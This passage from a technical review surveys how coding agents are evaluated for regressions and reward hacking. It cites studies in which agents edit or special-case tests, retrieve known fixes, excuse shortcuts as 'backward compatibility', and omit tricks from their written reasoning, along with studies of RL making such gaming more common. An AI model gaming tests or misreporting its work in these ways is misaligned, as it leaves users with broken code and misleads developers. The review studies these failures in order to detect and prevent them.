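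The second criterion is the process the agent followed. Only the agent's steps can reveal whether it retrieved an existing fix, and *The Verification Horizon* argues more generally that tests of the final code cannot tell legitimate debugging from a shortcut. But a good process can produce a bad patch. An agent might reproduce the date-parser bug, edit one line, run every available test and still break the parsing of written-out months. Whether a step is legitimate also depends on the setting. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, points out that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the material around it. A developer would normally be pleased if an agent found an existing fix.

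Intent is the third candidate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't properly solve the intended task. It calls the pass a "violation" only if there is also evidence of a way around the evaluation, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one case, an agent wrote all seven tests that a task requested but put them in the wrong file, and the grader didn't detect the mistake. In another, an agent asked for the "verbatim" contents of the project's own test file and reproduced its expected values. The distinction helps whoever has to repair the benchmark, because the first case calls for a better grader and the second for a more secure environment.

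Intent is hard to establish, though. One ImpossibleBench task asked for Django's MySQL code to use new option names, while an altered test expected the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the old name priority and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Human judges also disagree. Two of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation. They agreed on 31, and one was consistently harsher.

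An evaluator measuring regressions has to look at behaviour first, because users lose "5 March 2026" whatever the agent intended. The evaluator also needs to examine the process to know which patches are the agent's own work. Intent matters more to developers who want to predict what an agent will do the next time it faces a weak test.

### Tests the agent never saw

A held-out test applies the first criterion directly. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used such tests to measure how often patches fit only the tests that guided them. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one existing tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue's description. The researchers then ran the benchmark's official tests on the patches that passed their generated tests.

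Their study also found, as noted earlier, that letting two models revise their patches produced 22 more passing patches each, most of them wrong. The models could change the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. In a final experiment, the researchers replaced the generated test with the official tests for the requested fix to see whether patches that passed them would break existing behaviour.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
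|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the official tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed the generated test, after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the official tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |
| Passed the official tests of the requested fix, after seeing them | 223 | 194 |
| Of these, broke existing behaviour | 13 (5.8%) | 22 (11.3%) |

The wrong patches raised the failure rate, and the number of correct ones overstates the benefit of revision. One of Claude's eight correct patches was for a task it had already solved, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five. Hiding the generated test and telling the model only whether its patch had passed didn't solve the problem, since 13 of the 18 newly passing patches were still wrong.

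One of the revised patches shows how this can cause a regression. Django's admin pages displayed structured data in Python's notation, and the issue was a request to display it as JSON. The generated test checked one simple value, and the revised patch passed. But when a value couldn't be converted to JSON, the patch displayed a placeholder for missing data. The official test requires such values to appear in Python's notation, as they did before the patch.

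The last row of the table measures regressions most directly. The models in that row are old, so current rates may be very different. But no one had trained them to pass these tests, and nothing in the experiment required them to cheat. Ahmed and colleagues also did not separate failures caused by weak generated tests from those caused by weak patches.

A held-out test can therefore establish that a patch is wrong, but not why. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues run into this problem in SpecBench, where agents build 30 programs from scratch, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features in ways the specification requires. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as

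Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Some of the gap was deliberate, as with the compiler that stored its answers. But an agent can also produce a gap by honestly building each feature and failing to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap reflects a lack of skill.

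### Tests that contradict the task

To find out whether an agent will game a test, Zhong and colleagues used tests that contradict the issue, so that no honest solution can pass. For example, if the issue asks `parse_date` to ignore clock times but a test expects "2026-03-05 14:30" to return 6 March, an agent that follows the issue would return 5 March and fail.

ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks by either changing one expected value or adding a check that contradicts an existing one. It excluded any altered task that the reference fix or an empty patch could still pass. The agents could read and edit the tests but were told to leave them alone, put the specification first, and stop and explain if the tests contradicted it.

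GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with an added contradiction. It passed only 2.9% of 103 single-function programming problems with a changed value. To pass the tasks with an added contradiction, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also used special-casing and more elaborate tricks.

The rates depended heavily on the conditions:

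- Looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate on contradictory programming problems from 1% to 92%.
- Giving GPT-5 a way to ask for human help lowered its rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. The same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Hiding the tests cut the rate almost to zero but also reduced performance on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not special-casing.

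The method shows what an agent will do when it can see the tests and cannot pass them honestly, but not how often it games tests that it could pass by doing the work. A pass also doesn't always prove cheating. Zhong and colleagues note that most of the few agents that passed without seeing the tests seemed to have written code that tolerated unexpected cases.

More capable models generally passed ImpossibleBench's impossible tests at higher rates, whereas weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench. This is probably because SpecBench mixes gaming with incomplete work, while ImpossibleBench mostly measures willingness to break the rules. The ImpossibleBench models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents. The rates also don't measure regressions, because a patch can satisfy an impossible test without breaking anything that used to work.

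### Two graders for one patch

Detecting interference requires a different check. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) ran each submitted program through a lenient grader and a strict one. The lenient grader is an ordinary test run, in which the agent's own files can affect the reported results. The strict grader calls the agent's function in a separate process with the same inputs and checks the answers itself.

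A case counted as confirmed interference only when a program passed the lenient grader, failed the strict one and contained one of three known tricks. Finding a trick is not enough on its own, because the suspicious code may never run, or the program may be correct without it. Failing the strict grader is not enough either, because a program can fail it for an unrelated reason. Requiring all three conditions means that the method misses any trick the code detector doesn't recognise.

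The strict grader cannot catch special-casing, because it uses the same inputs and the stored answers are correct for those. For two of the Qwen models in the experiment, most of the programs that passed the strict grader used special-casing. Catching it requires a third run, with the strict grader and fresh inputs.

| Lenient grader | Strict grader, same inputs | Strict grader, fresh inputs | Likely explanations |
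|---|---|---|---|
| pass | fail | fail | Interference, or an error in the strict grader |
| pass | pass | fail | Special-casing, or an honest fix that fits only the tests seen |
| pass | pass | pass | A genuine fix, or a retrieved one |

You can usually tell the two explanations in the middle row apart by reading the code, because a list of stored answers looks nothing like an honest mistake. Neither reading the code nor running more tests can distinguish the explanations in the bottom row.

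### Replaying the patch in a clean environment

Another way to prevent interference is to grade only the agent's patch, as SWE-bench does, and discard the rest of its workspace. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this for both training and evaluation in *One to More, More to One*. They also remove from the patch any unsupported binary files and leftovers from running the software, and add the held-out tests only after applying the patch to a fresh copy of the environment.

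Edited tests, altered packages and programs left running in the agent's workspace can't affect the result of the replay. A pass shows that the source changes alone satisfy the tests, but those changes may still special-case the tests, and the agent may not have worked them out itself. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues therefore also scan the agent's steps for attempts to fetch the answer from outside. They count each confirmed case as a zero in the agent's average, because excluding it could raise that average.

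*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of checks. The model's developers grade each patch in a separate environment, and a second model then examines passing submissions for signs of gaming.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) gives some idea of why developers add defences against test-gaming. Before its developers added them, agents read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. The first two figures are upper limits on gaming, because developers often read a project's history to learn why a line exists, and a good patch often includes new tests.

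Strict environments can also reject correct patches. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) discusses tasks in which the reference fix updates an external package. If the grader runs offline and has stored only the version that the reference fix uses, a correct patch that uses another version will fail. Developers usually check a grader by confirming that the reference fix passes and an empty patch fails, and this grader would pass both checks. As with the Pylint task, the failure could be mistaken for a regression.

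### Reviewing the agent's steps

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined how agents arrived at passing solutions. They collected runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified and kept 47 tasks with at least five passing runs each. For each task, their program merged several passing runs into a map of successful routes. It then scored every run from 0 to 100 by how well the run matched the map and how sensibly it moved from exploring to editing to checking.

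Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored below 47, and the team called these "lucky". They set the cut-off close to the score that best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot sample, so a lucky pass is roughly a passing run that scored like a failing one. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
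| Incomplete fix | 41 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Quick fix with no checking | 19 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

None of these is cheating, and the 15 valid but unusual runs are false alarms in a search for bad patches. The 41 incomplete fixes are more worrying, but the program identified them by their limited overlap with other solutions, and no additional test showed that they were wrong. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing which patches to test further than for identifying faulty ones. The 19 unchecked fixes, 17 of them from Claude Opus 4.6, are good candidates for further testing because an agent that runs no tests cannot notice what it has broken.

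Deliberate gaming is harder for reviewers to detect. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to review runs that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the single-function problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where they sometimes accepted plausible excuses such as backward compatibility.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably settle the matter. Hu and colleagues checked the reasoning that accompanied confirmed interference. In about 30% of cases for two Qwen models, and nearly all cases for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, it omitted the trick or presented it as legitimate. These are small models that the researchers had deliberately taught about the tricks, so the percentages may not apply to commercial agents. (Whether RL itself makes gaming more common is a separate question.)

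Retrieval is easier to spot, because the agent has to open the answer before it can copy it.

### How much retrieval inflates a score

Jain had an automated reviewer read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without showing it which runs had passed. The reviewer flagged 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had retrieved the known fix. The agent usually found the fix on the public web, and less often in project history left in the benchmark environment.

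Jain then repeated the benchmark with the later history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer retrieve them. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those problems itself. The share may be higher, because some of the drop may have come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet.

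Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI reviewed 3,810 passing runs across five benchmarks. One language model labelled each run, a second challenged the label, and a third settled disagreements. Violations were most common on SWE-Bench Pro, where most of them involved retrieving the reference solution. The last column uses only tasks that the compared models had all passed, with a smaller set for the two newest models.

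| Model | Tasks | Passed | Confirmed violation | Otherwise unearned | Legitimate | Violation rate, matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 | 0% |

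Fable 5.1 had more legitimate passes than Fable 5 (32 compared with 13) but passed fewer tasks overall (36 compared with 52), so the pass rate alone would make it look worse. Fable 5 had violations on 36 of the matched tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of those 36 tasks, at least 20 without a violation. This fits the estimate from Jain's figures that a model often retrieves answers it doesn't need.

The table doesn't show that the newest models are more honest. Agents had different levels of access to history and the internet across runs, so GPT-6 Astra may have had fewer chances to retrieve anything. Opus 4.7 made three attempts at each task, while the others made one. A single violating pass counts against a task, so the extra attempts inflate Opus 4.7's rate relative to the others.

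Blocking retrieval is also hard because an agent may have more than one route to the protected material. In one task, Luo and colleagues removed the route an agent had used and confirmed that repeating its steps no longer worked. However, one in seven fresh attempts found another copy of the material elsewhere in the environment. After they removed that copy too, no later attempt reached the material. Repeating an old exploit tests only one route, so evaluators also need new attempts by capable agents.

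Retrieval matters for measuring regressions because copied fixes make an agent look safer than it is. A benchmark that uses the maintainers' fix as its standard will find no regressions in an exact copy. If a share c of passing patches are copies, and an evaluator finds regressions in a share r of all passing patches, the rate among the agent's own patches is

r / (1 − c)

If the measured regression rate is 4% and the retrieval rate is Jain's 63%, about 11% of the agent's own passing patches would cause regressions. A newer model that retrieves more answers could therefore appear to cause fewer regressions than its predecessor, even if its own patches cause them just as often.

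## What RL training does to regressions and test-gaming

A newer model usually differs from an older one in size, data and fine-tuning as well as in RL, and commit records don't show how a developer trained either. To show that RL causes or prevents regressions, an evaluator needs the same model from just before and just after the RL stage, working on the same tasks with the same scaffold and settings. If bᵢ and aᵢ are the shares of attempts at task i that cause a regression before and after training, the effect over n tasks is

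(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

The evaluator needs several attempts per task because a model's results vary from run to run. Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, scored 31.0% on the DeepSWE benchmark's public leaderboard but 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it with the same scaffold.

Training also changes which tasks an agent solves, and this can change its regression rate. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 40 easy tasks before training, and 2 of those patches contain a silent regression. After training it passes the same 40, again with 2 regressions, and also 20 harder tasks, with 4 regressions. The regression rate among passing patches has doubled from 5% to 10%, although the agent does no worse on the tasks it could already solve. An evaluator can separate the effect of solving harder tasks from a change in regressions on the same tasks by also comparing the models on the tasks both solve.

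The result also depends on when training stops. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model whose score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% and then fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 training steps. The decline was barely visible in the training reward.

A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of a whole training run. To find out whether one part, such as the reward, caused the change, researchers have to train two copies of the same model in runs that differ only in that part.

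### What each reward encourages

Suppose a task has 12 target tests, which check the requested behaviour, and 100 tests of existing behaviour. The table shows how four rewards would score four attempts at it. The last column uses a method called CodeLift.

| Attempt | Target tests passed | Existing tests broken | Plain pass rate | All or nothing | Partial credit, but zero after any regression | CodeLift |
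|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 0.991 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 0.973 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| C | 12 | 20, all from one mistake | 0.821 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D (empty patch) | 0 | 0 | 0.893 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The plain pass rate, the share of all 112 tests that pass, ranks A above B because A's three extra target tests outweigh the one test it broke. It also ranks the empty patch above C, even though C does everything the user asked for and its 20 broken tests all come from a single mistake. The penalty for a regression therefore grows with the number of tests that cover it.

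The reward that drops to zero after any regression gives B the highest score, and an agent can't make up for a regression by adding features. This reward gives A, C and D the same score, so breaking one test scores the same as doing nothing. The all-or-nothing reward gives all four the same score.

Behaviour that no test covers does not affect any of these rewards. If B had also broken the parsing of "5 March 2026", it would still earn 0.75.

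In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the plain pass rate punished regressions too harshly when used as a training reward. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on R2E-Gym, a public collection of software tasks, and its performance collapsed within 50 steps. Among patches that changed any test result, the average penalty for a regression was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages. Training was teaching the agent to avoid regressions by making little progress, which an evaluator who counted only regressions might have mistaken for an improvement.

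Their alternative compares the attempts within a group. Tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches count as one, and so do patches with identical results. If d(g) is the share of distinct patches that fail test group g, the group's weight is

w(g) = d(g) / Σ d(h)

where the sum runs over all the test groups. In the example, C's 20 broken tests become one group with a weight of 0.2, assuming that A's broken test isn't among them. The 79 existing tests that every attempt passes get no weight. C now scores well above the empty patch, but A still beats B, so this reward also lets an agent trade existing behaviour for new features.

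With CodeLift, the model reached 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.6% with an all-or-nothing reward. Xu and colleagues also found that, late in training, the pass rate fell less often, and by less, between checkpoints within an attempt. This is some evidence that the agent broke less code as it worked, though an agent can repair broken code before it submits. Each method had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the difference.

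### Training with a penalty for regressions

Mehta and colleagues used the reward that prefers B. If G is 1 when every pass-to-pass test passes and 0 otherwise, and Fⱼ is the result of target check j out of N, the reward is

R = G × (1/N) Σ Fⱼ

Kimi K2.7 Code was trained for about one pass over 1,700 expert-written tasks. The first 1,000 were changes to real repositories. The last 700 were command-line tasks with no pass-to-pass tests, so the regression penalty never applied during that part of training.

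The model's score rose on all six benchmarks that the team tried.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL | After RL | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
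| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the intervals include zero, but the combined gain is clear: 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. (The combined figure leaves out Terminal-Bench 3, because version 4 is a revision of it.)

To see what training had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same task by the model before and after training. One task was to stop a website's page contents from jumping as they loaded, while keeping the visible elements, styling and analytics. The original model stopped the jumping partly by deleting two components, and judged the deletion harmless in its final review. The trained model listed what had to stay before it edited anything, and kept both components.

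This is the behaviour the reward was meant to teach. But the pairs come only from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved. The trained model passed all the tests in every pair, so the pairs can't include a case where it broke a tested feature. They would look the same if training had prevented regressions on some tasks and caused as many on others. Comparing two runs of the original model would also produce such pairs, since each run solves some tasks that the other fails.

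Mehta and colleagues report a regression rate only for the original model, so their results don't directly show whether training changed that rate. In their own DeepSWE run, 84% of the original model's 83 failed attempts still passed every pass-to-pass test, so about 13 attempts broke at least one. The trained model solved 19 more tasks than the original did in that run. Even if it avoided all 13 of those regressions, at least six of the newly solved tasks must have another explanation.

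The team also had no second run with a different reward, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed. The repository tasks, like the website task, state what must not change, but users rarely do this when they file an issue. An agent that has learned to follow a list of things to preserve may still break a date format that nobody mentioned.

### Wrong patches in the training data

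A penalty for regressions works only if the tests detect them. The usual check on a training task is that its tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix, but this doesn't show whether the tests would also accept a wrong patch.

Liu and colleagues applied the usual check to 21,099 tasks from three public collections, and 17,861 passed. An agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model then wrote plausible but wrong patches for the tasks that passed and graded the patches with the training grader. A wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 of those tasks (30%).

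The share of tasks found to be vulnerable depends on the model attacking them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked two models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issues. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The 30% in *Arctic-SWE* could therefore be too low for a more capable model. That figure also doesn't measure how often a model in training would write such a patch without being asked.

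Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured that more directly in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection mined from GitHub, and examined 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. They counted a patch as a false positive if two language models judged it wrong and a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patched code. These false positives are regressions because the patch changed behavior that the reference fix preserved. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches caused a regression. One patch to the data library pandas, for example, passed every test but ignored an option called `into`.

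Two of the researchers checked 15 of these patches without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. If that sample is typical, the true share of confirmed regressions is about 17% to 21%. However, for another 37.3%, the models either couldn't agree that the patch was correct or had no working counterexample. Either way, this small model was causing many silent regressions before any RL training.

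Models can also learn from wrong patches before RL, because developers often fine-tune them on recorded attempts that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 such attempts from SWE-smith, a collection whose tasks come from bugs inserted into working code. In 19.4%, the patch gave a different result from the reference fix on a case the issue described. A model reviewer judged that most of these differences were harmless or unclear, which left 6.9% as wrong fixes. A similar audit of R2E-Gym found 5.4%. One wrong fix in SWE-smith special-cased the path that a test checked. Another loaded only 400 of a project's 589 lexers, the components that split source code into tokens.

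Some of these may be incomplete fixes rather than regressions, because the starting code in SWE-smith already contains the inserted bug. Rajan's audit also doesn't measure what a model learns from such data.

### Training on stricter tests

If models learn bad habits from loose tests, stricter tests should help. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for most of their 5,351 tasks with loose tests, then trained two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stricter ones. The copy trained with stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never scored above 55.5%, even after 350 steps.

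The copy with the original tests nevertheless looked better in training. By step 250 it had "mastered" 40.9% of its tasks (all eight attempts passed), compared with 29.0% for the other copy. The tasks were identical, so part of the first copy's apparent mastery must have come from wrong patches that the original tests accepted.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found no clear benefit from adding regression tests to training. They turned their counterexamples into 493 new regression tests, covering 143 of 512 training tasks, and trained Qwen3.5-9B with and without them. The model trained with the new tests scored 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Both differences are well within the variation between runs.

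The two results may not conflict. Liu and colleagues used stricter tests on every task in their comparison, while Zhang and colleagues had them for about a quarter of tasks, and those tests caught only a quarter of the false positives. But Liu and colleagues appear to have relied on single training runs, while Zhang and colleagues trained each version three times, so some of the larger effect Liu and colleagues found could be luck.

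The benchmarks' official tests miss many regressions, so neither held-out score measures them. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring them by also running their new tests on patches from the training runs. About 19% of passing patches on the 143 tasks failed the new regression tests, and that share held steady throughout RL with the original tests, even as the model improved.

Rewarding the model for passing the new tests hardly helped. In the two runs where a comparison was possible, the model trained on the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model that had never been graded on them.

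In this experiment, RL neither taught the model careful habits that carried over to untested behaviour nor made it noticeably worse. The evidence is limited because training was short, with each task appearing only two or three times. The new tests also came from mistakes the model made before RL, so they would probably miss any new kind of regression it learned during training.

Tests that are too strict may also encourage regressions. Zhang and colleagues judged the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. In a task from `moto`, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the tests required a second feature that wasn't in the issue. Of 40 training attempts, 30 did what was requested in the issue but received no reward. The only rewarded attempt had gone beyond the request. A model that learns from such tasks to make unrequested changes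 has more chances to break something. Training on audited tasks led to held-out scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original tasks, but the researchers didn't test whether it reduced regressions.

### When RL teaches a model to game tests

There is clearer evidence that test-gaming rises after RL, at least where the training tasks allow it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment to study this. The model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It submits two files, one with its answer and one with the test. It can fill in the expression honestly, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The reward depends only on whether the test passes, and the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

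In the first experiment, two of eight open models trained directly with RL learned to game the test, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, usually changed the target to a number it could reach.

Next, they fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated without being prompted to. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gamed the test in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

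To test the cause, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout the same RL training, and the model solved more problems honestly than in any other version of the experiment. This is strong evidence that the few cheating examples introduced the habit and RL made it dominant.

Test-gaming also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where models copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, a model judge flagged 3% as gaming before any training and 38% after fine-tuning and RL. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RL, so RL caused that increase.

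Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar jump with multi-step agents. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on deliberately exploitable coding tasks, then tested it on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by breaking the rules. Its pass rate rose from 3% to 38% on the single-function problems, but only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real maintenance.

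They also trained the model beforehand to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, but it still learned to game the coding tests. On simple writing tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, it exploited the rule about half as often as the model without that training.

The most widely applicable comparison is also the least controlled. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines, where an agent could do the work honestly or take a shortcut. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, but R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, while V3 was mainly fine-tuned on examples. The gap could therefore come from R1-Zero's RL, from the fine-tuning it lacked, or from both.

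Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. At other companies too, models trained mainly by RL to reason at length took more shortcuts than the same company's other models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained partly with RL, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the comparisons that follow one model through training.

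| Model | Training between the two measurements | What was measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Khalifa and colleagues) | Fine-tuning with 1.2% cheating examples, then RL with an editable test | Passing HumanEval solutions that game the visible tests | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B (Khalifa and colleagues) | RL with an editable test | The same | 3% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b (Khursheed and colleagues) | RL on deliberately exploitable coding tasks | Passes on impossible single-function problems | 3% | 38% |
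| Qwen3.5-9B (Zhang and colleagues) | RL with hidden tests | Passing patches that fail new regression tests | about 19% | about 19% |

The studies differ most clearly in how easy the training tasks were to exploit. The three increases came after training in which a model could edit the test or take another shortcut the developers had left open. Zhang and colleagues' model never saw the tests that graded it. Thaman's results are consistent with this, although they involved no retraining. Limiting file access and checking each step more strictly cut shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

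Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code had a way to cheat and didn't use it, so the opportunity alone isn't enough. RL can only reinforce what a model already tries. If a model cheats in a share h of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one cheating attempt is 1 − (1 − h)⁸. That is 0.8% when h is 0.1%, and 7.7% when h is 1%. A small increase in how often a model cheats before RL can give RL many more chances to reward cheating. This may be why so few bad examples had such a large effect. It also makes the wrong fixes in public fine-tuning data more worrying, even though most of them are probably honest mistakes.

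Model size explains less. With RL alone, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat while Llama 3.1 8B did not. After fine-tuning on data with 1.2% cheating examples, the larger Qwen models cheated far more than the smaller ones. But when Khalifa and colleagues raised the share to 5% or more, even Llama 3.2 3B came to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

The studies also measure different things, so the rise in gaming is compatible with the flat regression rate. The arithmetic game has no existing features to break, so a model can cheat in every attempt without causing a regression. Zhang and colleagues' tests detect broken behaviour but not whether the model was gaming anything.

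A before-and-after comparison can also lead researchers to blame the wrong feature of the training. One of Khursheed and colleagues' rule-trained models lied more often on a test of honesty after RL, whether the training tasks were exploitable or were ordinary bug-fixing tasks from SWE-smith. Without the SWE-smith run, the researchers could easily have attributed the increase to learning to cheat on the exploitable tasks.

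## Building an evaluation from past regressions

To find out whether RL changes how often an agent breaks untested behaviour, an evaluator needs tests that were not used in training. Project histories contain many such tests, because developers who fix a regression, often months after someone introduced it, usually add a test for the behaviour that broke. An evaluator can restore the code from before the regression, give an agent the task the developer was working on when they introduced it, and run the later test on the agent's patch.

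Researchers have already published benchmarks that replay old tasks this way. The control tasks and the comparison across RL training described below are proposals.

### Benchmarks built from old mistakes

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with 4,993 memory-safety vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, each with a program that triggers it. The SZZ algorithm found a candidate for the commit that introduced the vulnerability in 1,632 cases. The benchmark kept the 254 where the trigger worked on that commit but not on its parent or on the fixed version, and further checks left 105 tasks. The agent starts from the parent commit and has to implement the original change from a description that doesn't mention security. The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code for 46.7% of tasks, and code that was both correct and secure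 for 23.8%.

These are the right versions to run, but a parent commit that lacks a feature can't be attacked through that feature. Some of the tasks therefore probably involve new faults in new code rather than regressions. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) has 186 similar tasks, but according to Chen, Huang and colleagues, those tasks start from the commit just before the fix, so the agent doesn't face the situation in which the developer made the mistake.

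*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) replays ordinary bugs in 212 tasks. Each task comes from a pair of PRs in which the second fixes a bug that the first introduced. In one pair, the first PR changed how the testing tool pytest recognises a virtual environment (a separate set of installed packages). Within 23 days, users of the package manager conda reported that pytest was collecting test files from their installed packages.

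Eleven models solved 60.7% of the original tasks on average, but their patches also passed the second PR's tests on only 14.8%. Five of the models fixed the defect 91.2% of the time when the researchers described it to them, so noticing the defect was harder than fixing it.

About three-quarters of the patches that solved the original task failed the later tests. That is far above the 8% to 12% that Wang, Pradel and Liu's results suggested for ordinary benchmark tasks, partly because every task here involves a developer's mistake. Patel and colleagues also didn't require the later tests to pass before the first PR, so their tasks mix regressions with behavior that never worked.

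Two other collections contain past regressions but use them for different jobs.

| | Tasks | Agent starts from | Later check must pass on the parent | Agent's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | 105 | The parent | Yes | Make the original change |
| Patel and colleagues | 212 | The parent | No | Make the original change |
| Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* | 172, of which 83 used | The introducing commit | No | Find the bug, repair it or write a test for it |
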